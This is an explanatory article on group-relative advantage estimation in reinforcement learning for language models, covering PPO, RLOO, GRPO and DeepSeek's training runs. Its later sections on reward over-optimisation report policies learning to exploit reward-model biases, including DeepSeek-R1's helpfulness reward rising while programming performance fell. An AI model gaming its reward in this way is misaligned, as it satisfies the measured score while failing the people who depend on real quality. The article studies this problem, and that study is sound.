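# Group-relative advantage estimation in training reasoning models

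## Rewards, baselines and advantages in training language models

Group-relative advantage estimation is a technique for training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers receive numerical scores, called rewards, that guide its later attempts. The model produces several answers to each training prompt. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for that prompt, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. The DeepSeekMath paper, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2024, introduced the best-known version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The technique is used mainly to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they give a result.

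GRPO removes the value model, a network that predicts how much reward an answer will earn. It can run with or without a reward model, a separate network that assigns the reward, and many projects that use GRPO have replaced the reward model with a program that checks the answers. Descriptions of GRPO sometimes confuse these two changes. For example, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) introduces GRPO as a method that does not require an estimated reward model.

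### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes from the text so far. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. Reinforcement learning therefore treats the model as a *policy* that assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. An answer here includes any reasoning before the final result.

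Training aims to increase the expected reward J, which is the average of the reward r(x, y) over the answers that the policy would give. Nobody can list all possible answers, so the algorithm samples some and estimates from them which way to move the model's parameters, θ. The *policy gradient* supplies the estimate:

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

E is the average over sampled answers, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of answer y fastest. The formula multiplies this direction by the reward, so a large positive reward pushes the answer's probability up strongly, a negative reward pushes it down, and a reward of zero has no effect.

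The logarithm appears because a change in an answer's probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm. This turns a sum over all possible answers into an average that a computer can estimate from sampled ones. The logarithm also turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that, in practice, the update adds up token log-probabilities and weights them by a score. Ronald Williams published the basic algorithm in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

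### Baselines and advantages

Raw rewards make updates noisy. If every answer earns between 8 and 10, the algorithm raises the probability of every answer it samples, including poor ones, and good answers gain on them only because their probability is raised slightly more over many samples. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* b, roughly the expected reward for that prompt. The difference r − b, called the *advantage*, replaces the reward in the formula. A positive advantage means that an answer did better than expected.

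Subtracting b looks as if it might change what the model learns, but on average it does not. The extra term in the update is b times the average of ∇ log π(y | x), and that average is zero. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the steps:

Σ π ∇ log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities of all answers always add up to one, so their changes must add up to zero. The baseline b can come outside the sum over answers only if it is the same whichever answer the policy samples, though it may differ from prompt to prompt.

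An example with two answers shows the effect on noise. Suppose answer A earns a reward of 10 and answer B earns 8. The probability of A is the standard logistic function of a single parameter θ, and the policy currently gives each answer a probability of one half. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to θ is then +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

| | Update if A comes up | Update if B comes up | Average update |
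|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 10 × 0.5 = +5 | 8 × (−0.5) = −4 | +0.5 |
| Baseline of 9 | 1 × 0.5 = +0.5 | (−1) × (−0.5) = +0.5 | +0.5 |

Both rows have the same average. Without the baseline, a single sample can move the parameter far in the wrong direction, but with it, either sample gives exactly the average update. This exact match depends on the even odds. If A has a probability of 0.8, the expected reward is 9.6 and the average update is 0.32 with or without the baseline, but subtracting 9.6 cuts the standard deviation of the update by a factor of seven, from 3.36 to 0.48.

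The baseline also changes how wrong answers affect training. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong answers contribute nothing to the gradient in plain REINFORCE. Subtracting a baseline of, say, 0.5 gives a wrong answer an advantage of −0.5, so the update makes it less likely.

One choice for the baseline b is a moving average of all past rewards, which takes little compute but ignores differences in difficulty between prompts. A reward of 0.5 may be excellent on a very hard problem but poor on an easy one, so a good baseline has to be specific to the prompt. Two common ways to get one are to train a network to predict the reward and to sample the same prompt several times and average the rewards.

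### Reward model, value model and verifier

A *reward model* is a network that takes a prompt and a finished answer and returns a score. Developers usually train it on many pairs of answers, each labelled with the one that a person or another AI system preferred. A *verifier* also scores finished answers, but it uses a fixed check, such as comparing the final number with a known solution or running code against tests. A *value model*, or critic, takes the prompt and the answer so far and estimates the reward that the finished answer will get.

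Either a reward model or a verifier defines what counts as a good answer, so replacing one with the other changes the target of training. The value model supplies only the baseline, so replacing it with the average reward over several answers changes how noisy the training updates are.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method before GRPO, used a value model, and the earlier recipe for training chat assistants added a reward model. The usual source cited for this recipe is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting comparisons. PPO then trained the policy using that model's scores, while a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reference model, was used to keep the trained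 policy from changing too much. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, list having to hold all four networks (the policy, value model, reward model and reference model) in memory as a main drawback of the method.

People confuse reward models and value models partly because of how developers build them. OpenAI started InstructGPT's value model from the weights of its reward model, and others have done the same. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which closely reproduces such a training method for summarising text, describes the trained value model as in effect a reward model for each token. The two are similar, but the value model predicts a score that the reward model gives only once, at the end of the answer.

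These forecasts let PPO assign a different advantage to each token. Suppose the value model estimates the chance of a correct result at 0.4 after the second line of a calculation and 0.9 after the third. In the simplest version of the method, the third line gets an advantage of 0.5, the increase in that estimate. PPO normally blends short-range and long-range comparisons, a method called generalised advantage estimation. Shen and colleagues note that relying on an inexact value model lowers the noise but can bias the update, so that it points in a wrong direction even on average.

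PPO can use a verifier in place of the reward model and still keep its value model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, reports training models this way. The verifier gave 10 points for a correct answer and none otherwise, on mathematics problems and on instructions with checkable constraints. The developers found that adding the reward model's scores to the verifier's made results noisier, but starting the value model from the reward model's weights gave the best score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *VASPO* (2026) describes the same setup in current work, where a verifier determines the outcome and a value function provides the baseline.

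### What PPO's ratio and clipping do

Sampling answers is slow, so PPO takes several update steps on the same batch; Lambert says one to four are common. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the answers. PPO corrects for this with a *probability ratio* ρ, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO multiplies the advantage by this ratio, which starts at 1. If a token's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12, its ratio is 1.2.

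Left alone, this correction could reward ever larger changes on the strength of a few old samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore clip the ratio to a range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, with ε = 0.2 as a typical setting, and maximise

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes 1.2, because the policy has already raised it enough on this evidence. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8. If the policy has moved the wrong way, so that a good token has become less likely, the minimum keeps the unclipped term and the correction goes ahead in full.

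Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2, and −0.39 without clipping or any other limit, largely because of a very low score on one task. Clipping seems to matter less for language models, which start with a much better policy than an untrained robot controller does. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time in its language-model runs, and that removing it made no meaningful difference to learning.

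### Reward over-optimisation

Clipping limits how much a policy can change in one round of updates, but many small rounds can still move it far from its starting point. The danger is *reward over-optimisation*, in which training keeps raising the measured reward while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its labels. They could then compare a policy's score from the smaller model it was optimised against with its score from the large one. Some reward errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which still ranks all answers correctly. Errors that favour particular kinds of answer are harmful because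 training makes those answers more common. The InstructGPT recipe guards against this with a *KL penalty*, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model. A better baseline does not guard against it, because it reduces the noise in the update but leaves the expected update unchanged, so a reward that favours padded answers will still push the policy towards them.

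### Using other answers as the baseline

In place of a trained predictor, one can sample several answers to the same prompt and let them serve as each other's baseline. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, proposed this for a network that learns to plan short tours through 20 cities, and reported that it needed less data for the same performance. In a later paper, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, credit the underlying idea to work by Mnih and Rezende in 2016. The method now goes by the name REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). For K answers with rewards r₁ to r_K, the advantage of answer i is

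Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (K − 1)

If one of four answers is correct, it gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. When each answer's baseline is the average reward of the other three, the correct answer has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1, while each wrong answer has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer, which is the condition for an unbiased update. Subtracting the average of all four rewards would give advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, each a quarter smaller in magnitude.

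Ahmadian and colleagues applied RLOO to training language models on human preferences. They argued that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible continuations, so the extreme noise that motivated PPO's value model hardly arises. Because the reward model scores only complete answers, they also treated each answer as one action and gave all its tokens the same advantage. In their experiments, even plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and dataset, and RLOO beat PPO in every case. However, RLOO needs more time to generate the extra answers.

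Comparing answers with one another does not require a verifier. Ahmadian and colleagues did it with a learned reward model and no value model. A training method can take its rewards from a reward model or a verifier, with or without a value model, and all four combinations have been used. InstructGPT paired a reward model with a value model, Tülu 3 paired a verifier with a value model, and DeepSeek's R1 learned mathematics from a verifier without a value model.

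GRPO belongs to the same family as RLOO. It takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average (which includes that answer), and divides by the group's standard deviation. A *group* is the set of answers to one prompt, and a training batch holds many groups. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026), for example, sampled 8 answers to each of 128 prompts at every step. The batch therefore held 1,024 answers, but GRPO compares each one only with the 7 others to the same prompt. Averaging over the whole batch would bring back the problem of unequal difficulty, making mediocre answers to easy prompts look like successes.

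GRPO's advantages depend on the size of the rewards in a group as well as their order. If four answers receive rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1, their advantages are about 1.70, −0.28, −0.57 and −0.85. The second-best answer gets a negative advantage because the outlier raises the mean to 4. Choi and colleagues propose discarding the sizes and spacing the ranks evenly from 2 to −2, which gives the second-best answer +0.67. They argue that reward models, which learn from comparisons, are more reliable about which answer is better than about how much better it is. On summarisation and chat tasks, the rank-only version reached GRPO's final reward earlier in training. If a verifier awards only 1 or 0, the rewards have no unequal gaps for ranking to remove.

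## How DeepSeekMath replaced the value model with a group average

GRPO first appeared in February 2024, in a paper that was mostly about training data. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) describes how DeepSeek gathered 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from the web and used them in training a model with 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on 776,000 mathematics problems with solutions, and finally trained it with GRPO. DeepSeek later reported using GRPO to train specialist versions of its V4 models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, before merging the specialists into one model.

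### Why DeepSeek dropped the value model

DeepSeekMath dropped the value model mainly to save memory. PPO trains two networks, the policy and the value model, while the reward model and the reference model stay frozen. Shao and colleagues note that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, and Shen and colleagues estimate that it roughly doubles memory and computation.

A common training set-up uses about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter it trains (two copies of the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages) and 2 bytes for each frozen parameter. If all four networks have 7 billion parameters, the policy and the value model take about 112 gigabytes each and the two frozen networks take 14 each, for a total of about 252 gigabytes. Removing the value model reduces the total to about 140. These figures exclude the working memory for the text itself, which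 varies with answer length.

Shao and colleagues also doubted that the value model could make accurate estimates. The reward model usually scores only the last token of an answer, so the value model has to learn from that one score how much reward to expect at every earlier token. A group average estimates only the expected reward for the question as a whole, not for partial answers.

### The algorithm step by step

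For each question in a training batch, GRPO does the following:

1. The current policy generates a group of G answers.
2. The reward model gives each answer a score, r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Every token of answer i receives the same advantage, Aᵢ.
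5. The algorithm updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective and a KL penalty, then returns to step 1 with new questions.

Suppose that a group has eight answers, and that the two correct ones score 1 and the six wrong ones score 0. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

√[ (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 ] = √0.1875 = 0.433

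| | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 correct answers | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Each of the 6 wrong answers | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The advantages add up to zero, since the two of +1.73 cancel the six of −0.58. Some statistical software divides by seven instead of eight when computing a standard deviation, which would give advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

Each +1.73 advantage applies to every token in its answer. If a correct solution contains a mistake that the model later corrected, the tokens in the mistake get the same +1.73 as those in the correction. PPO's value model could in principle have given them different advantages. GRPO relies on averaging over many groups, in which useful steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

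Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Scores of 100 and 0 would produce the same advantages as 1 and 0, and so would scores of 0.51 and 0.50. This can be a problem when a learned reward model assigns the scores, because a difference of 0.01 may be noise, yet it produces advantages as large as a difference of 1 would. DeepSeek later dropped the division. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on one of its general-purpose models, the advantage is the reward minus the group mean.

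### The full objective

The quantity that GRPO maximises is

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β Dᵢₜ } ]

E is the average over questions and the groups of answers sampled for them. i runs over the G answers in a group, t runs over the tokens in an answer, and |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. The formula averages over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers. The probability ratio ρᵢₜ and the clipping range ε work as they do in PPO. Dᵢₜ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model at that token, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that distance.

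The only change from PPO inside the min( ) is the source of the advantage. In DeepSeekMath's own training, moreover, clipping had no effect. DeepSeek updated the policy once after each round of sampling, so the policy being updated was always the one that had just generated the answers, and every ratio equalled 1. The update for each token then reduces to the direction that raises its log-probability, multiplied by

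Aᵢ + β (π_ref / π − 1)

where π and π_ref are the token's probabilities under the policy and under the reference model. Without the second term, this is REINFORCE with a baseline and a rescaled reward, averaged over the length of each answer.

### How GRPO measures distance from the reference model

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is the average of log(π / π_ref) over tokens that the policy samples. It is zero when the two give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. The simplest estimate takes this logarithm for the one token that the policy actually produced. GRPO uses a different formula:

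D = π_ref / π − log(π_ref / π) − 1

The formula comes from *Approximating KL Divergence*, a 2020 blog post by John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper. Schulman explained that the plain logarithm has the right average but is often negative, which makes it noisy. Adding a quantity whose average is zero and which tends to move in the opposite direction reduces the noise. π_ref / π − 1 is such a quantity, because averaging the ratio over the policy's own samples cancels π and leaves the sum of the reference model's probabilities, which is 1.

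Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the reference model gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.19. The plain logarithm returns +0.47 for the likelier token and −0.92 for the other, while GRPO's formula returns 0.10 and 0.58. Both average 0.19 over many samples, but GRPO's estimates are closer together and never fall below zero. In one of Schulman's tests, with two bell curves very close together, the standard deviation of the estimate was 20 times the true value with the plain logarithm and 1.42 times with the formula GRPO uses.

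The InstructGPT recipe subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. Shao and colleagues put it directly into the objective to avoid complicating the advantage calculation, but this introduced an error. Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that an estimate of the divergence can have the right average value and still push the policy in the wrong direction. The divergence depends on the policy through both the logarithm and which tokens the policy samples, but differentiating the estimate accounts only for the logarithm. For a single token, GRPO's penalty therefore follows the gradient of the reversed divergence, in which the policy and the reference model swap places.

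The size of the error depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. With β = 0.04, DeepSeekMath's setting, if the policy samples a token that training has made 100 times less likely than it is under the reference model, the penalty adds 0.04 × 99 = 3.96 to the token's weight. This is more than double the advantage of a correct answer in the group of eight. If training has made the token 100 times more likely, the penalty subtracts only 0.04. The correct gradient for a single token would use −β log(π / π_ref), which gives +0.18 and −0.18 in these two cases. GRPO's penalty therefore does little to lower the probability of tokens that training has made much more likely, and it occasionally produces a very large update that raises the probability of a token that training has made much less likely.

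Both gradients vanish when the policy matches the reference model, so the difference matters most in long runs that take the policy far away. In small experiments where they could compute the best policy exactly, Tang and Munos found that training with GRPO's version settled on a different policy from the intended one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy updates and unstable training to the same flaw and corrects it by multiplying the estimate by the ratio ρ. Although ρ equals 1 at the first update, its gradient does not vanish, and it supplies the missing part:

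(1 − π_ref / π) + D = log(π / π_ref)

The first term on the left is the weight from differentiating D, and the second is the weight from differentiating ρ. Their sum is the correct weight for reducing the divergence.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that nearly every implementation of GRPO still has the error. It recommends moving the KL penalty back into the reward until software libraries adopt the correction. This helps only if the penalty uses the plain logarithm, because *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that GRPO's formula gives a biased gradient whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss. The question may matter less for mathematics, where DeepSeek reports that a weak KL penalty, or none, can give better results.

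### The reward model behind the first version

The worked example used rewards of 1 and 0, as a verifier would give. DeepSeekMath's policy learned instead from a trained reward model, which DeepSeek built from its 7-billion-parameter base model, so GRPO removed the value model but kept a learned reward model.

A verifier was used one stage earlier, to label the reward model's training data. DeepSeek followed the recipe of *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study by an overlapping team. To train a reward model for whole answers, researchers sample many solutions to problems with known results, and a program checks each final result and labels the solution right or wrong. The reward model then learns to predict the label. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is still labeled right, so the reward model can learn to score such solutions highly.

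Using the check directly would have been simpler, and DeepSeek did so at scale a year later with R1. In DeepSeekMath, Shao and colleagues saw a benefit in graded scores, which let the algorithm reinforce some answers more strongly than others. They also argued that comparing answers within a group suits reward models because these usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. That argument applies better to chat assistants than to their own experiment, where the reward model learned from labels of right and wrong.

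### Scoring each step

In what Shao and colleagues call *outcome supervision*, the reward model gives each solution a single score at the end, which doesn't show where a long solution went wrong. They also tried *process supervision*, in which the reward model scores every reasoning step.

Labels for steps are harder to get than labels for results. *Math-Shepherd* avoided human annotators by having a language model finish the solution eight times from each step. It defines two kinds of label. The more lenient one marks a step as good if at least one attempt reaches the correct result, and the other is the fraction of attempts that do. The team used the yes-or-no label because it was easier to train on.

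GRPO then pools the scores of all steps in all answers of the group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The advantage of a token is the sum of these normalised scores for its own step and every later step. Suppose that a group holds only two answers, each with two steps:

| | Score of step 1 | Score of step 2 | Advantage in step 1 | Advantage in step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
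| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.8 | +1.03 | +0.34 |
| Answer B | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.03 | −1.71 |

The mean score is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.29. Both answers open with an equally good step, but the opening of answer B gets a negative advantage because a bad step followed it. The bad step still gets a larger penalty than the opening, whereas outcome supervision would give both steps the same advantage. The sum also gives the opening tokens of an answer with ten above-average steps a larger advantage than those of an answer with three equally good steps, even if both answers are correct.

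On a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter version of the model, process supervision did better than outcome supervision on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Process supervision requires a reward model that can judge partial solutions, and Shao and colleagues describe building such models efficiently as an open problem.

### Retraining the reward model

A reward model learns from answers produced by an earlier policy. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like that data and the reward model's scores become less reliable, which can lead to reward over-optimisation. Shao and colleagues therefore tried an iterative variant with three nested loops. The innermost loop updates the policy on one batch of answers, and the middle loop draws new questions and samples new groups. After many such steps, the outer loop collects answers from the latest policy, labels them, and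 continues training the reward model on them. They also mixed in 10% of the older data to keep the reward model from forgetting its earlier training.

Each iteration of the outer loop also replaces the reference model with the current policy, so the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves within one iteration but not across several. The policy could therefore drift far enough to exploit reward model errors that a fixed reference would have kept it away from, and retraining the reward model must correct those errors.

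DeepSeek ran two rounds on the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH rose markedly, mostly in the first round. The improvement is real, because these scores come from checking answers to test problems, not from the reward model. Shao and colleagues did not track the reward model's scores against true accuracy during training, so it is unclear how much over-optimisation the retraining prevented.

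DeepSeek returned to the idea for problems with no final result to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade written proofs with 0, 0.5 or 1, starting from grades by human experts. This grader, which they call a verifier, is a learned reward model that also explains its scores. They used GRPO to train the grader and the model that writes the proofs in alternating rounds, adding new and harder proofs to the grader's training data. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure that pooled many gradings of each proof replaced the human experts. Using heavy computing power at test time, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

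### What the training achieved

The main DeepSeekMath run used about 144,000 English questions related to GSM8K and MATH. The policy generated 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens to each question. The KL coefficient β was 0.04, and the batch size was 1,024. If the batch size counts answers, as is usual, each batch covered 16 questions.

| Test | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.9% | 88.2% |
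| MATH (competition problems) | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (school mathematics in Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese school mathematics) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

On GSM8K, the share of wrong answers fell by almost a third, from 17.1% to 11.8%. Scores also rose on the two Chinese tests, even though the reinforcement learning stage contained no Chinese questions. On MATH, the final score of 51.7% put a small open model within two points of GPT-4 at the time. The base model reached 36.2% after training on web text, fine-tuning on solutions added 10.6 points, and GRPO added only the last 4.9.

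The table compares the model with itself before training, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from GRPO specifically rather than from reinforcement learning in general. DeepSeekMath did not include a PPO run from the same starting point. The closest comparison is *Math-Shepherd*, which used PPO with step-by-step rewards to raise the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Those gains are close to GRPO's, but the two projects used different starting models and training data, so the comparison cannot show which method learns better. The case for GRPO in 2024 was that it got good results without PPO's large value model.

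Shao and colleagues compared GRPO with a simpler method, *online rejection sampling fine-tuning*, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. This method samples answers from the current policy, discards the wrong ones and trains the policy to imitate the rest. In the group of eight, the two correct answers would each get a weight of 1 and the six wrong ones a weight of 0. An offline version takes all its answers from the model as it was before training. The online version performed about as well as the offline one early on and clearly better later, once the policy had changed enough for its answers to differ from the original model's.

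GRPO beat online rejection sampling on both GSM8K and MATH. Shao and colleagues credit its varying weights, which penalise wrong answers and reinforce good ones in proportion to their scores. But online rejection sampling selected answers with a rule that checked the result, while GRPO used the trained reward model, so the experiment changed two things at once. Some of GRPO's lead could come from the graded scores and some from the penalties, and the comparison does not separate them.

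In a last test, Shao and colleagues sampled K answers per problem from the 7-billion-parameter model, before and after GRPO, and scored them in two ways. Majority voting counts a problem as solved if the most common final result among the K answers is correct, while pass@k counts it as solved if any of them is correct. On both GSM8K and MATH, GRPO raised accuracy under majority voting but did not raise pass@k.

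## How DeepSeek-R1 used the method with a verifier and with a reward model

DeepSeek's next major use of GRPO paired it with both kinds of reward. *DeepSeek-R1*, which came out in January 2025 and appeared in *Nature* that September, describes two models that were both trained by comparing answers within groups. R1-Zero learned only from rules that checked its answers. R1 learned from similar rules and, late in training, from learned reward models as well. Group comparison alone did not prevent reward over-optimisation with a reward model. An expanded version of the report, from January 2026, includes a run in which the reward model's score rose while the policy got worse at programming problems.

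### R1-Zero's rule-based rewards

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would try. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another.

The reward had two parts with equal weight. For mathematics problems, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the known result and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it was based on running the program against test cases. The format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning inside the tags. Neither part scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to check automatically.

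Each training step used 512 answers, 16 for each of 32 questions, so the full 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

These gains are unlikely to come from memorised test questions. DeepSeek took its mathematics prompts from competitions held before 2023 and removed text that overlapped with the tests, although it acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad, which was held after the base model's training data ends.

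Little else constrained the policy. The KL coefficient was 0.001, a fortieth of DeepSeekMath's, and DeepSeek again replaced the reference model with the current policy at intervals, this time every 400 steps. Because the reward was dependable, training could move the policy far from the base model and still improve it.

DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. It had observed that they were prone to *reward hacking* in large-scale training, meaning that the policy exploits flaws in the reward. Retraining them, as DeepSeekMath had done, would also take a lot of computing power and complicate the process.

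### The helpfulness reward in R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model also did poorly on open-ended requests, which its rules could not score. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable, conversational examples.
2. It applied GRPO with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
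3. It fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems.
4. It applied GRPO again, with rules for reasoning tasks and reward models for general requests.

One of the reward models in the last stage scored helpfulness. To train it, DeepSeek had its V3 model compare each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. The helpfulness score covered only the final summary that a user would read, not the reasoning before it. A second reward model scored harmlessness and was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

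Despite these precautions, DeepSeek saw reward hacking with the helpfulness reward model. Its plot shows the reward trending upwards during training while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, declines. According to DeepSeek, the policy learned to produce answers that suited the reward model's biases, and this damaged its performance on complex reasoning.

The plot shows that a model can get worse while its group-relative reward rises, but it does not fully explain why. The helpfulness reward was not designed to measure programming skill, so some of the decline could be ordinary forgetting as training shifted towards other tasks. A direct test would have compared the helpfulness scores with new human judgements of the same answers.

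DeepSeek responded by limiting exposure. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and the general requests and preference rewards entered only in the final 400. The table compares R1-Zero with R1 before and after that stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat, win rate) | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
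| ArenaHard (chat) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Programming skill rose over the stage as a whole, so a short period of preference training did not cause the lasting damage seen in the plot. Chat scores rose most, but language models grade both chat tests, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's judging format to label the reward model's training pairs. Part of the gain may reflect a better fit to that style of judging. Human votes offer some independent support. In late January 2025, R1 tied for first place on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

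### Measuring over-optimisation

DeepSeek's decision to stop early fits the 2022 measurements by Gao and colleagues, in which a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The smaller "proxy" reward models trained on those labels had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning runs used PPO, so they included a value model.

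The gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues described it as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one:

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, α sets how quickly it rises, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain is 1.0 at a divergence of 1, peaks at 1.36 at a divergence of about 7.4, and returns to zero at about 55. Larger proxies had a lower β, which raises the peak and moves it to a greater divergence. A 6-billion-parameter policy did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion.

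Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the best gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. It made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would, though they warned that this result could depend on their settings. DeepSeek's 400-step limit similarly ends training before the policy has moved too far.

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

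√( min( log M, K ) )

Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting policy brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. More data raises this limit very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range Aouad and colleagues tested, increases √(log M) by only about 40%. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the formula fitted well even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. However, they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the result describes the reward models more directly than GRPO.

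Other recent work replaces the gold reward model with stronger language models as judges. It often concerns rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge model marks as met or unmet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge's score with the unanimous verdict of three leading models from different companies. Both scores use the same answers and criteria, so any gap comes from the judges. The panel is a better reference than the training judge, but it agrees with expert human graders only about as well as they agree with one another.

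### Over-optimisation in group-relative training

Other studies that combine group comparison with imperfect rewards have found the same problem. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model against a reward model built from about 700,000 human preference pairs. With GRPO and groups of four, the reward and the KL divergence both rose quickly, which they interpret as a sign of reward hacking. With their own method, which samples one answer per prompt and normalises rewards over the whole batch, the reward rose more steadily, with much less KL divergence.

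The final results make that interpretation less certain. On a separate chat test, GRPO scored 46.8 with answers averaging 860 tokens, and the alternative scored 46.7 with answers averaging 832. GRPO diverged further from its starting point to reach nearly the same score, which is inefficient, but a large divergence does not by itself show that quality fell.

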